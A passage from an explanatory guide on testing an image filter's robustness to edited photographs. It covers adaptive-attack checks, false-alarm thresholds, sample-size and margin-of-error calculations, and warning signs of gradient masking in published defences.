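They also run a random search with about as many queries, to make sure the planted examples aren't too easy to find. The method needs a size limit, so it suits the pixel-perturbation part of the fireworks test better than the captions. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to 13 published defences, the original attacks failed the check for 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An attack that passes the check could still be too weak for the real classifier, but withstanding an attack that fails it is no reason to trust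 a defence.

### Clean accuracy and false alarms

A filter that rejected every edited picture would pass all the tests on fireworks. The developers therefore also have to apply the same edits to harmless photographs, count how many the filter rejects, and measure its accuracy on unedited pictures. A test on fake speech alone would likewise have missed the largest shifts in the Proteus results.

The developers should fix the threshold for rejecting a picture before they compare filters. *SynthID-Image* sets each threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the most severe edits. To show with 95% confidence that the fireworks filter's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developers would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless photographs without a false alarm. Testing 100 photographs without a false alarm would only rule out rates above about 3%.

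The acceptable loss of clean accuracy depends on how the model is used. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable. A marketplace where sellers regularly disguise fireworks can reasonably accept a larger loss.

### How many photographs are enough

Suppose the filter correctly rejects 90% of 250 edited fireworks photographs. If these are a random sample, the approximate 95% margin of error is

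$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{250}}\approx0.037$$

The true figure could therefore plausibly be from 86.3% to 93.7%. With 40 inputs, the number of tasks in the PIPETTE comparison, the margin of error at the same accuracy would be over nine points. Reducing it to one point would take about 3,500 photographs.

Comparing two filters adds uncertainty, because both scores have a margin of error. If each filter is tested on its own sample of 250 photographs, a difference of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same photographs is usually better, because the developers can then look at the cases where only one filter is right.

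Making 50 edited copies of each of the 250 photographs produces 12,500 results, but they can't be treated as independent, because the copies of an unusually difficult photograph may all fail together. If the developers test all 34 of AugLy's image edits and calculate a 95% interval for each, they should expect one or two intervals to miss the true value by chance. The margin of error accounts only for the choice of photographs, so a claim about the training method also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

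### Signs of a misleading result

Researchers should look for the symptoms of gradient masking whenever an attack uses gradients. On rotations and shifts, though, a random search can beat a gradient attack even with an ordinary network. Other warning signs are:

- Doubling the number of attack steps still finds many more errors.
- The attack also fails on a similar model without the defence, or after the developers switch off the defence's randomness.
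- The test uses only the attack or the edits from training.
- The researchers attacked an older model and reused those examples on the new one.
- The results average over edits and don't show how many inputs survived all of them.
- The researchers edited only the inputs that the filter should catch.
- The attack's size limit, number of steps or search budget is missing. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness scores are particularly sensitive to such settings.

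Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can pass every item on a checklist like this, and advise against following one mechanically.

Zhang and colleagues report a clear example of the first sign. They trained a ResNet-18 with the method of Robey and colleagues, which concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest loss. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.8% under ten steps of PGD, 33.5% under 20 steps, and 0.0% under a Carlini-Wagner attack. The eight-point drop from doubling the PGD steps was already a reason to try a stronger attack. Researchers who had stopped at ten steps would have reported substantial robustness.
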